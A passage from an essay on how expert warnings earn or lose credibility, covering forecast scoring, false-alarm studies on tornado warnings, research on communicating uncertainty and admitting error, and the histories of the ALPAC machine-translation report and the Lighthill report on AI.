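Twenty warnings are enough only because the alarmist is wrong by a factor of ten. Smaller differences in accuracy take far more forecasts to detect. MacKay calculates that on questions that are really fifty-fifty, a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that it takes more than a thousand hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one. Contests with many entrants are even less informative. Aldous simulated a tournament with 100 questions and 300 contestants, the best of them almost perfectly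 accurate, and the winner most often ranked around hundredth in true accuracy. The best contestants gave nearly identical answers and so got nearly identical scores, while a few of the many weaker ones got lucky.

Few communities that advise governments on a technology have issued even twenty warnings that gave a probability and have since proved right or wrong. Two or three false alarms are far too little evidence to call such a community discredited, unless it stated those warnings as near certainties.

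### Dangers that people prevent

Some forecasts don't come true because people act on them. On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London published projections of how Covid-19 would spread in Britain under different policies. One graph showed demand for intensive care far exceeding the number of beds, even under the milder measures the government then favoured. Within days the government changed its strategy and introduced almost all the measures the team recommended. Infections and deaths then stayed below the levels projected without those measures, and critics called the model too pessimistic.

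The critics were treating a conditional statement as a forecast, according to van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*. A prediction is about what will happen, whereas a projection is about what would happen if certain assumptions held. By acting, the government made the assumptions of the worst projections false, which didn't make the projections wrong. Van Basshuysen and colleagues also conjecture that the controversy over the earlier model may have been one reason ministers refused when the government's scientific advisers called for a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown in autumn 2020.

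A forecast can prevent the event it predicts even if nobody intends it to. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, discusses a standard example from the 1960s in which an economist forecasts a wheat glut and a fall in price. Farmers believe the forecast and plant other crops, so the glut doesn't happen.

A fair audience would allow for prevention when judging a source's record. Suppose precautions avert four in five of the dangers that would otherwise have occurred. The dangers to which the reliable source gives a 10% chance then occur 2% of the time, and the alarmist's occur 0.2% of the time, so ten non-events lower trust to 0.45 instead of 0.28. Without this allowance, people penalise experts for warnings that helped prevent harm. But the allowance also protects alarmists, because anyone whose prediction fails can say that the warning worked. People still argue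 about whether the year 2000 computer problem was averted or exaggerated.

To settle such an argument, somebody has to estimate what would have happened without the precaution. Van Basshuysen and colleagues cite a proposal to judge a policy model by comparing the difference it projected between acting and not acting with the policy's actual effect. The actual effect is hard to isolate because people also change their behaviour on their own, and in many places they cut their contacts before any rule required it.

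### Experts who protect their reputation

The arithmetic so far assumes that experts say what they believe, but an expert who wants to look accurate may have reason not to. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who receives private evidence about the world and then makes a report. Abler experts receive more informative evidence. An evaluator later sees what happened and revises their opinion of the expert's ability. The expert cares only about that opinion.

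An expert who cares mainly about being proved right will withhold the evidence of rare catastrophes that the audience needs. Suppose a danger has a 4% chance of occurring and the expert's evidence points the right way 70% of the time. If the evidence points to danger, the chance rises to about 9% by Bayes' rule, which makes a precaution worth taking if it costs 5% of the loss it would prevent. But there is still a 91% chance that the danger won't occur, so the expert will report that all is well. In this simple version of the model, with only two possible reports, the expert is honest only if the danger's initial probability lies between 30% and 70%.

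When the evidence comes in finer degrees, experts in Ottaviani and Sørensen's main examples move their reports towards what people already expect, because extreme predictions look like the product of bad information. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011) explain in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* that an audience that understands this can trust the expert's report on which way the evidence points, but not on how strong it is. If experts speak one after another, later ones may also follow earlier ones and keep contrary evidence to themselves, a result that Ottaviani (2006) derives in *Professional advice*. Ten experts who agree may therefore give an audience little more evidence than the first two or three did.

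Competition for attention instead encourages bold forecasts. If only the most accurate forecaster becomes famous, a bold forecast is less likely to win, but a bold winner shares the fame with fewer others. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two motives and find that forecasters hedge when reputation matters more, exaggerate when the contest matters more, and are honest only if the two balance. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory test by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, partly supports the theory. Participants were more truthful when the outcome was more uncertain, as predicted, but also behaved in two ways that the standard theory doesn't predict.

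A payment rule can remove the incentive to hide a small risk. MacKay describes one that pays earthquake forecasters 1 − q, where q is the probability they state, and adds the natural logarithm of q, a negative number, if an earthquake strikes. Someone who raises the forecast from one in a million to one in ten gives up a tenth of their pay whether or not an earthquake strikes, but if one does, they lose 2.3 times their usual pay instead of 13.8 times. Under this rule the best strategy is to state the true probability. Experts who advise governments usually face nearly the opposite incentive, because a false alarm embarrasses them within months, while no one in particular is blamed for a danger that nobody mentioned.

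### How often to warn

Some people who worry about AI have turned the cost-loss argument into a criticism of how the public treats warnings. If a catastrophe would be a hundred times worse than a needless precaution, they argue, as many as 99 false alarms are worth raising for each real one. Aesop's boy was lying, but people now accuse anyone who was openly alarmed about something that turned out fine of "crying wolf". Experts who fear the accusation will save their one warning until nobody could deny the danger, and by then it may be too late. On this view, even protesting that nobody on one's own side warned about some earlier AI model is a mistake, because it concedes that a single warning that didn't come true would have been shameful. People who make this argument would still scrutinize alarmists, by recording and scoring the predictions of people and movements.

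But the 99 false alarms are worth it only if the people who must respond share the shepherd's ratio. A shepherd may think a wolf is a hundred times worse than a false alarm, while the neighbours, who own fewer of the sheep and do the running, think it is ten times worse. The shepherd may then think a twentieth false alarm is worth raising when the neighbours no longer think it worth answering, and nobody comes for the twenty-first.

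Other critics accept the arithmetic but point out that the audience doesn't judge experts by it. If people lose faith after one or two non-events, an expert who knows this has a reason to hold back until a warning is most needed, just as Roulston and Smith's forecaster does better with a higher threshold. Defenders answer that it is better to criticise the public's habit than to adapt to it. Holding back also creates a practical problem, because once an audience learns that experts adjust their warnings for effect, it has to guess what probability they actually mean by 10%.

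A warning with no date, like Soddy's about the earth exploding, can never be proved wrong, and critics suspect that fear of embarrassment will drive experts towards such warnings. Under Bayes' rule, though, such a warning earns no trust, so an audience whose trust began at 0.50 stays there. Graded alerts are a better compromise. Counter-terrorism agencies agree in advance on several levels of alert and on the response to each. A low-probability warning then triggers a modest precaution, and fewer people feel cheated when nothing happens.

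How much an expert should hold back depends on how quickly real audiences stop listening, which nobody can work out from the arithmetic alone.

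## What studies find about false alarms, stated uncertainty and admitted error

The best evidence on how quickly false alarms make people stop listening comes from American tornado warnings. Forecasters issue many of them, each for a particular area and period, and the National Weather Service records whether a tornado then touched down. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, by Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, reports that 74% of warnings over five years were false alarms. People have not stopped taking cover despite this rate.

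### Tornado warnings

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States that differed in the share of tornado warnings that were false alarms, holding other influences on casualties constant. Where that share was one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries 14% to 32% higher. The national share fell over those years, which by their estimate cut deaths by 4% to 11%. Longer notice of a tornado also saved lives, and the two effects were about equal. Simmons and Sutter conclude that forecasters couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

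Casualty records don't show whether victims ignored a warning or never heard it, and areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the analysis missed. Trainor and colleagues therefore asked people what they had done. Between 2008 and 2010, their interviewers telephoned households within a few weeks of 17 severe weather events, most of them tornadoes, and completed 804 interviews. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have protected themselves. The coefficients imply that ten extra percentage points of false alarms went with about 18% lower odds of taking any action, and about 39% lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing. But having no family emergency plan went with 54% lower odds of acting, about the same difference as 38 extra points of false alarms.

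The respondents hardly noticed the false alarms. Trainor and colleagues asked them to rate how often false alarms happened in their area, from 1 for never to 10 for all the time. About 65% answered 1 or 2, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, the official ratio predicted what people did but not how they rated the frequency of false alarms, and the ratings didn't predict what people did. Perhaps people who have gone to the basement several times for nothing are a little slower to go next time, without forming a low opinion of the forecasters. Or perhaps they follow neighbours who have stopped reacting. Trainor and colleagues don't settle on an explanation.

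For *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), Ripberger, Silva and colleagues matched a large regional survey with the weather service's records of tornadoes and tornado warnings. People who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take cover in response to a hypothetical warning. Their opinions of the warnings' accuracy partly reflected the actual record of false alarms and missed tornadoes where they lived.

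The two surveys disagree less than they seem to. Ripberger and colleagues asked the same people about accuracy, trust and an imagined future, and people tend to give consistent answers. Trainor and colleagues asked about something respondents had recently done or not done. Ripberger and colleagues also counted missed tornadoes, which people probably remember better than false alarms. Before adding the controls, Trainor and colleagues did find a tiny correlation (0.075) between the official ratio and people's ratings.

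Neither survey is conclusive. Only 11% of the households in Trainor and colleagues' sample answered the survey, and 31% of respondents were over 65, compared with 13% of the population in those counties. The team urges caution about its main result, and earlier studies of hurricanes and floods found that false alarms had no effect. On balance, false alarms probably do make people respond less to warnings, but gradually, and much less sharply than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

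People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% of respondents described a reasonable warning of something that then didn't happen. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and a few of them thought the forecasters had lied. When an expert community's warning doesn't come true, its audience will include both groups, and only the second has a reason to doubt the community's honesty.

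### Repeated decisions in the laboratory

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) varied the false alarm rate in an experiment, reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*. Over a series of nights, participants saw a forecast of the overnight low and a recommendation from a decision aid, then decided whether to salt a town's roads. They paid a large penalty if they left the roads unsalted and the temperature fell below freezing. Some groups got many more false alarms from the aid than others.

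Participants made worse decisions when the false alarm rate was very high or very low. Very low rates probably led to worse decisions because a forecasting aid that almost never raises a false alarm gives no warning on many nights when salting the roads would be prudent. Lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference to how often participants followed the advice or how well they decided, but adding a probability to the forecast improved both. An expert who holds back a few marginal warnings to protect their credibility may therefore gain little, and would do better to give the odds.

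Bolton and Katok studied a game in which players could risk a loss or pay to avoid the risk. Plain recommendations were better at keeping players to the choice that would be best without any forecast. Stated probabilities were better at getting them to depart from that choice when the forecast called for it, which is usually what people who warn of a new danger want. Forecasts that gave both a probability and a recommendation had most of the advantages of each. Explaining how the risk figures led to the recommendation didn't make up for leaving the figures out.

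### Stating uncertainty before the outcome is known

Many experts fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Whether it does may depend on what they are uncertain about. A measured fact, such as last quarter's unemployment, is uncertain because the data are limited, and more data would help. A forecast is uncertain for that reason and also because of chance. Claims about a technology's capabilities can be either measurements, such as "the model solved 40% of the problems", or forecasts, such as "models will solve 90% of them by 2028". Listeners might forgive uncertainty about the future more readily, since nobody can know the future, or they might trust any statement about the future less.

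Most research on stated uncertainty is about measured facts. In the first of five experiments in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some texts gave only a number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others added a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Average trust in the people who wrote the report was, in the same order, 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19.

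Small differences in format affected trust in the later experiments. Readers trusted "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" about as much as the bare number, but trusted "116,000 (±99,000)" less, although the two intervals are identical. Adding the word "estimated" didn't lower trust, apparently because readers didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty. Making the range half or twice as wide hardly changed how uncertain the number seemed, so readers without context probably can't tell a precise estimate from a rough one.

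The fifth experiment took place on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Visitors to a story on the labour market saw one of three versions of its first figure: unemployment of 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 people who answered a short survey, those who saw the range found the figure less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

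Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the test between March and May 2020 with 10,519 people in 12 countries (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). All read that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught Covid-19 needed hospital care. One group also saw the range, from 10% to 34%, and another group read that the percentage was uncertain. The table shows the difference in trust, in standard deviations, compared with readers who saw no uncertainty. The figures for van der Bles and colleagues pool their four online experiments, with 4,249 participants.

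| | Range, van der Bles and colleagues | Range, Kerr and colleagues | Vague sentence, van der Bles and colleagues | Vague sentence, Kerr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.55 | −0.19 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.21 | −0.09 |

Giving a number as a range slightly reduces people's trust in the number, which is reasonable because it might be wrong. It barely reduces their trust in the source. Describing the uncertainty vaguely in words reduces trust in both by more. Kerr and colleagues did not find that admitting uncertainty increased trust in any of their comparisons, so experts shouldn't count on candour to make them more popular.

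In May 2020, Kerr and colleagues showed 2,309 people in Britain either the current number of Covid-19 deaths, about 555 a day, or the number forecast for the following week, about 591 a day. People who saw a number with no mention of uncertainty thought the forecast less certain than the current figure, but trusted it and the people who produced it just as much. Adding a range did not reduce trust in either number, while a vague sentence about uncertainty reduced trust in both numbers but not in the people who produced them. The comparison is imperfect because the team used real figures, and the forecast's range was much wider (371 to 1,081, against 439 to 698).

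In *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, however, Kreps and Kriner (2020) ran five survey experiments on Covid-19 with more than 6,000 Americans. According to Kerr and colleagues, people who saw a projection of future deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists in general than people who saw a single number. Kerr and colleagues had surveyed people in Britain and asked only about trust in those who produced the number. Kreps and Kriner surveyed a country where the political parties were fighting over the science. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

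Kreps and Kriner also tested the opposite strategy, dramatising the most alarming projections, and found that it raised support for using models to guide policy by 21%. But when projections were later reversed, the gain could shrink or turn into a loss of trust in science. Criticism of the science by Democratic politicians did more damage than criticism by Republicans, probably because the public expected it from Republicans.

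Admitting uncertainty can raise or lower trust, depending on what people already believe. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, asked 600 Americans how safe they thought Covid-19 vaccines were. Participants then read that the vaccines either were or weren't linked to Bell's palsy, a paralysis of the face. Half of the texts also explained why the evidence was uncertain. Admitting the uncertainty lowered readers' trust in the information and its source when the evidence fitted their beliefs, and raised it when the evidence contradicted them. The team found the same pattern among 1,001 people who read about extreme weather.

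This conflicts with an experiment by van der Bles and colleagues on migration figures, in which supporters and opponents of immigration reacted to uncertainty in the same way. Dries and colleagues suspect that those figures weren't controversial enough to divide the two groups. Their own study also expressed uncertainty in sentences rather than numbers, and sentences tend to have larger effects on trust. If their result holds for technology, a scientist who hedges a warning about AI will gain some trust among people who doubt the danger and lose some among people who already fear it. An average over both groups would show little change, which may be one reason so many studies find small effects.

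Nearly all of this research measures trust minutes after people read a text. Gretton and Mastroianni, who advise the Canadian government on behaviour, warn in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (2025) that stating uncertainty may have different effects in the long term than in the short term. The main difference is that people eventually find out whether the expert was right.

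### When the forecast looks wrong

Events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls unlikely will sometimes happen. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark studied how this affects the forecaster's credibility. They told 291 people about an erupting volcano. A volcanologist said it was "unlikely" that the lava would flow 3.5 kilometres, or put the likelihood at 20%, or gave both the word and the number. Participants rated the volcanologist before and after learning that the lava had flowed further than that.

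Before the unlikely event happened, the wording of the forecast made no reliable difference to the expert's credibility. Afterwards, credibility fell with every wording, but it fell least for "20% likelihood" and most for "unlikely". Putting the number in brackets after the word, as in "unlikely (20% likelihood)", did significantly worse than giving the number alone. In two more experiments, with 243 and 246 people and stories of floods and forest fires, "10–30% likelihood" and "15–25% likelihood" preserved credibility about as well as "20% likelihood". An expert who doesn't know the exact probability can therefore give a range and keep about as much credibility as with a single figure.

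Jenkins and colleagues think the word "unlikely" does badly because it directs attention to the event not happening. In related experiments, people asked to complete a sentence about an "unlikely" outcome tended to choose one that had never occurred. They seem to take the word to mean close to impossible, although unlikely events do sometimes happen.

The choice between a word and a number changed how people rated the expert, but it had no significant effect on the decisions they made before or after the outcome. Participants in the volcano study decided whether to evacuate a city, and those in the flood and fire studies said what they would pay for insurance. Experts who lose credibility on a questionnaire may not lose influence over decisions.

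These experiments covered only forecasts that looked wrong afterwards, but *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) also covered forecasts that looked right. Its participants, 258 in one experiment and 601 in another, imagined consulting a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser either called a large rise "unlikely" or "likely", or gave a probability of 20% or 70% in the first experiment and 25% or 75% in the second. Participants followed the forecast, learned what the stock did, and rated the adviser.

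When advisers gave a stock a low chance of rising and it rose anyway, those who had stated the chance as a number were more credible than those who had used words, by 0.96 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.80 in the second. When the stock didn't rise, those who had used words were more credible, by 0.80 and 0.46. For forecasts of a high chance, the choice between a number and words made no difference, which agrees with what Jenkins, Harris and Lark found in *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (2017).

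Collins and Mandel's explanation is that people hear advice in a probability word. Saying a stock is "unlikely to rise" sounds like "don't buy", while "a 25% chance of rising" could be a reason to buy or not to buy. An adviser who says "unlikely" therefore gets credit if the stock falls and blame if it rises. In the second experiment, credibility depended on whether the advice people thought they had heard turned out well. Once Collins and Mandel took this into account, the accuracy of the stated probability made no difference to credibility. People also didn't take "unlikely" to mean a low probability. When asked to express it as a percentage, they gave an average of 48%.

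An adviser who cares only about reputation therefore has a reason to be vague. Suppose a well-calibrated adviser makes many forecasts of a 25% chance. Three times in four the event doesn't happen, and the word wins by 0.46. One time in four it does, and the number wins by 0.80. On average, the word comes out ahead by

0.75 × 0.46 − 0.25 × 0.80 ≈ 0.15

standard deviations. This is a rough estimate from one imaginary stock, but the advantage of the word should grow as the event gets rarer, because the number wins only when the event occurs. Those who warn of rare disasters have the strongest incentive to avoid numbers, although their audience, which has to weigh the cost of a precaution against the risk, needs them most. Collins and Mandel recommend keeping the two messages apart, with a number for the forecast and an argument for the advice. Bolton and Katok's players did well with much the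 same combination.

*Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, a 2007 paper by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, reports two experiments on how people judge witnesses. People usually find a confident witness more believable than a hesitant one. But an error hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about the mistaken detail, and after an error the hesitant witness could seem more credible than the confident one. Listeners were evidently judging whether the witnesses knew the limits of their own knowledge.

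People can mark down a confident adviser who was wrong only if they learn about the error. Sunita Sah, Don Moore and Robert MacCoun tested this in *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013). When people could see how accurate advisers had been, they gave low ratings to those who were confident and wrong. When that information was missing or cost money, confident advisers were more persuasive whether or not they were accurate, and people were less interested in buying the records of the advisers who sounded surest. Long-range claims about a technology resemble the second situation because nobody can check them for years.

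### Admitting an error

*No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer, 2021) tested how readers respond when researchers raise doubts about their own work. In the first study, 337 German-speaking adults read an invented interview with a psychologist, Dr Romberg. He said either that he now doubted the results of one of his old studies because it had weaknesses, or that he had no doubts because it had none. He also said whether he would adopt reforms, such as publishing his data. Readers thought the self-critical Romberg more honest and well-meaning, and no less competent. His plans for reform had a much larger effect. On a six-point scale, readers rated the credibility of his future work at about 4.2 or 4.3 if he planned reforms, and below 3 if he refused them. It made no difference whether he promised some reforms or many.

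That design can't show whether participants rewarded a researcher for self-criticism or penalized one for denying any doubt. The second study, with 365 people, therefore included a researcher who said nothing about doubts.

| Average rating out of 6 | Denied having doubts | Said nothing about doubts | Expressed doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
| Honesty and goodwill | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
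| Credibility of future work | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

Expressing doubts about the findings made no difference beyond the margin of error compared with saying nothing, but insisting that they were definite lowered the researcher's ratings on every measure. In a separate test by the same team, announcing reforms helped. Readers rated the credibility of future work at 4.31 for a researcher who planned reforms, 3.76 for one who was undecided and 3.46 for one who refused.

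The researcher in these interviews admitted very little. He volunteered a doubt about an old study of group size that had harmed nobody, and no critic had exposed him. Altenmüller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a science blogger admitted a plain mistake, overgeneralising a result. Readers of the admission thought the blogger less expert, but more honest and well-meaning. Altenmüller and colleagues suggest that their researcher avoided looking less expert because he credited his doubts to better knowledge of methods, which made him look as if he had learned something, while the blogger only looked careless. The participants may also have been unusually friendly to science, since the team recruited them through university mailing lists and social networks, and 90% of those in the second study were students or graduates.

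In 2015, Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg asked 281 published scientists about researchers whose findings other teams had failed to reproduce. The scientists overestimated how much such a failure would hurt a researcher's reputation, and they thought better of a researcher who admitted being wrong than of one who didn't. Scientists' opinions of one another matter to an expert community because scientists often choose who sits on advisory committees.

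Experts may have the best chance of avoiding the penalty if they say beforehand that they might change their minds. In the Undark interview *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), the psychologist Charlotte Dries argues that people who know from the start that the evidence may change will be less disappointed when the guidance does, and less likely to think the experts incompetent or dishonest. Governments often didn't do this during the pandemic. *Informed decisions about public health and social measures* (2025) describes how authorities changed their advice without always explaining why, which led some people to find it untruthful. But Dries's argument is a prediction, and the experiments described here didn't follow the same people from an early caveat to a later reversal.

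### Officials as an audience

None of these experiments tested ministers, legislators or regulators, and some findings probably apply to them better than others. The results on prior belief should apply well, because politicians have public positions to defend and constantly hear evidence for or against them. The advantage of a range over a vague sentence probably applies too, because an official comparing the cost of a precaution with the risk can use "between 10% and 30%" but not "there is some uncertainty".

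The cry-wolf results are harder to apply to warnings about technology. Participants in LeClerc and Joslyn's and Bolton and Katok's experiments made repeated decisions and soon learned how each turned out. A minister may hear only two or three serious warnings about a technology in a career, and may leave office before anyone knows whether they were right. The minister is more like the participants in Sah and colleagues' experiment who couldn't see the advisers' records and followed the confident advisers. But ministers have staff who could look up advisers' records, if someone has kept them.

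Officials also think about blame. A household that ignores a tornado warning mostly risks its own safety, but a minister who ignores a warning has to answer for it in public. This should make officials slower than households to disregard an expert who has raised false alarms, at least while the precaution is cheap. Their advisers worry about blame too. Collins and Mandel mention a common assumption in intelligence agencies that vague words protect analysts when a forecast goes wrong. Jenkins and colleagues' results contradict this assumption for events that were called "unlikely" but happened, which are the failures most likely to lead to an inquiry.

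Almost all of the experiments measure what people think of an individual expert, such as a volcanologist, a stock adviser or a psychologist. Expert communities consist of many people who disagree, and an official who has lost faith in one of them can ask another. Researchers have mostly had to learn from history what officials do when a whole field has been wrong.

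## Promises not kept: machine translation and British AI research

In the 1960s American officials asked a committee whether research on machine translation was worth its cost, and in the 1970s British officials asked a mathematician a similar question about artificial intelligence. Both answers were harsh, and public money for both fields was scarce for years afterwards. AI researchers still tell the two stories as a warning about broken promises, although historians have found that parts of the usual version are wrong.

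### A demonstration with 250 words

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences, spelled in English letters, into a computer. The machine almost immediately printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The New York Times put the story on its front page the next day.

IBM had built the system with Georgetown University, where Léon Dostert, once Eisenhower's personal interpreter, ran the institute of languages. Dostert went to the first conference on machine translation in 1952 as a sceptic and came home convinced that the field needed a practical demonstration. *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment Demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) reports that the system contained only 250 vocabulary items (stems and endings) and six rules of grammar. The team chose a small number of sentences, some from organic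 chemistry and some on general topics.

The newspapers mentioned the demonstration's small scale, the kind of caveat that Rutherford's readers never saw. They also reported Dostert's predictions. IBM's press release quoted him as expecting that in five years, perhaps three, machines might well be translating between several languages in important fields. Hutchins concludes that the demonstration raised hopes of high-quality automatic translation soon.

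A system with 250 chosen items can largely avoid the main difficulty of translation, that most words can be translated in several ways. If each word of a 20-word sentence has only two possible translations, there are about a million combinations. The audience could therefore learn very little from success on the chosen sentences about how the method would do on an ordinary Russian journal.

### What ALPAC measured

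By 1963 the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency had been paying for machine translation research for about a decade. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for independent advice, and the Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it.

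The committee's early decision to judge machine translation by its practical value settled much of the outcome. Its report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966), explains that the agencies could justify such research either as challenging science or as a practical investment with a clear promise of savings or better performance. The committee thought the motive had mostly been practical, so it asked whether the government needed translating machines. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), the committee considered only the American government's need for Russian documents. It found no shortage of translators. No government translating post was vacant, and one agency had 4,000 translators under contract but used about 300 in an average month.

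The committee then looked at quality, speed and cost. The psychologist John Carroll compared human and machine translations of scientific texts. Readers could decipher most of the unedited machine output, but it was sometimes wrong and made "slow and painful reading". The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division waited at least 65 days for translations from outside contractors and 109 days for those from its machine system, which was slower mainly because people had to correct and produce the output.

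The cost depended on the number of readers. Suppose the machine saves an amount S on translating a document, and a person's time reading a good human translation costs R. Carroll's results suggested that unedited output took twice as long to read, so each reader cost an extra R, and n readers used up the whole saving when

n > S/R.

The committee estimated that raw machine output was the cheaper choice for documents with fewer than about 20 readers, and the committee itself complained that agencies were translating material nobody had a definite plan to read.

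It was less even-handed about editing machine output. In one trial, eight translators found this harder than translating from scratch, eight found it easier and six found it about the same, but the main report quoted at length a translator who had found it a waste of time. It concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation", and recommended spending on aids for human translators, such as specialised glossaries, and on better ways to evaluate translations.

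### What Hutchins corrects

ALPAC printed samples from four recent systems beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration and invited readers to notice that the older translations were more readable. Hutchins regards this comparison as perhaps a major flaw in ALPAC's method. The four systems were translating unprepared general scientific text, with no chance to update their dictionaries, and two of them were still experimental prototypes, which the committee didn't mention. The 1954 system was built only to translate the sentences in its demonstration. The comparison was a fair criticism of the demonstration, which had misled people, but it was unfair to the later systems.

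ALPAC's best-known figure was the $20 million it said the government had spent on machine translation and closely related subjects. That total included $59,000 for ALPAC and almost $1.4 million for linguistic work at the University of Pennsylvania that people didn't consider directly related to translation even then. It also included $11.9 million in military grants to unnamed recipients, and Hutchins thinks much of this money went into computer equipment. He estimates American research on machine translation received closer to $12 or $13 million, though he agrees the return was poor.

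Machine translation research was declining before the report appeared, probably because the funding agencies could already see what the committee later described. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown's had received no funding after 1963. Wayne State University continued its work until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975.

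But the earlier decline doesn't explain why funding took so long to return. Hutchins dates the end of substantial American funding to the report and says the gap lasted some twenty years. He recalls that people kept quiet about an interest in machine translation, and in 1984 a conference of computational linguists held a panel on whether the field might suffer "another ALPAC".

Before publication, the Academy's reviewers worried that the report, read by itself, might also end support for computational linguistics, the wider study of language by computer. Pierce therefore wrote a separate statement asking for $2.5 to $3 million a year for that field. He argued that small experiments with miniature models of language had proved "seriously deceptive", so researchers needed enough money to work with large grammars and dictionaries. The committee thus blamed part of the failure on researchers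 promising large results from small demonstrations.

### Lighthill's verdict on AI

ALPAC's findings were used as evidence in Britain a few years later. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972) begins by explaining that the Science Research Council, which funded university science, was receiving more and more applications for work on AI. Edinburgh, one of the two main centres, wanted an expensive American computer. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill to write the survey. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, and he had no background in AI. He worked on the survey for 39 days and charged £12.60 a day.

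Researchers had made many predictions that Lighthill could compare with results. In 1960 the American AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically capable of replacing people in every function in organisations. While Lighthill was preparing his survey, "able and respected scientists" wrote to him that an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge might be built in the 1980s, and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000.

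The council published the survey together with several replies, as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), in *Lighthill Report*. Lighthill sorted the field into three categories:

| Category | Work it covered | Lighthill's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A: advanced automation | Recognising print and speech, translation, theorem proving, chemical analysis | Some respectable results, far fewer than researchers had hoped |
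| B: building robots, as a "bridge" between A and C | Machines with hands and eyes, programs for games, puzzles and toy blocks | Deeply discouraging, and failing as a bridge |
| C: computer studies of the central nervous system | Models of memory, vision and language in the brain | Some respectable results, mostly of use to psychology |

Lighthill called machine translation the field's "most notorious" disappointment and cited the Academy's 1966 review. He thought the money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". Chess programs played like a good amateur at an English county club. Conventional engineers, without any AI, had meanwhile built an automatic landing system for aircraft and convinced the safety authorities that it would fail less than once in ten million landings.

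Lighthill's general explanation was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that must choose among n options at each of r steps has n^r paths to search, so ten options over ten steps make ten billion paths, and ten more steps multiply that by ten billion. Faster computers hardly help against this growth. The programs that worked had been given detailed human knowledge of a narrow subject, which they used to rule out paths. His favourite was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements.

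In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) draws on Lighthill's papers to trace the criticism to Lighthill's career-long belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. Lighthill defined Category B as having no practical problem of its own, so it started at a disadvantage. Agar also notes the irony that Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, had drawn a very similar map of the field for the same council in the 1960s, with two large areas joined by a bridge that he marked with a question mark.

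### The replies

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, objected that the B in category B should stand for basic research. This research aimed to find general principles of intelligent behaviour, and it had produced the programming languages that the other two categories relied on. Building robots was useful because it revealed problems that people had been solving for the machine without noticing. For example, nobody had realised how messy ordinary pictures are until they tried to make a machine interpret one. Sutherland also thought the failure of the "wilder forecasts" was irrelevant to the merit of what researchers had achieved.

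The American AI pioneer John McCarthy agreed that Lighthill had overlooked the field's main purpose. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he pointed out that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that much of their work consisted of finding ways around it. But under the heading "Did We Deserve It?" he admitted that inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions with dates and been wrong. He wished they would express their hopes "in a more guarded form". McCarthy had himself bet £250 that chess programs would be much stronger by 1978, and he lost.

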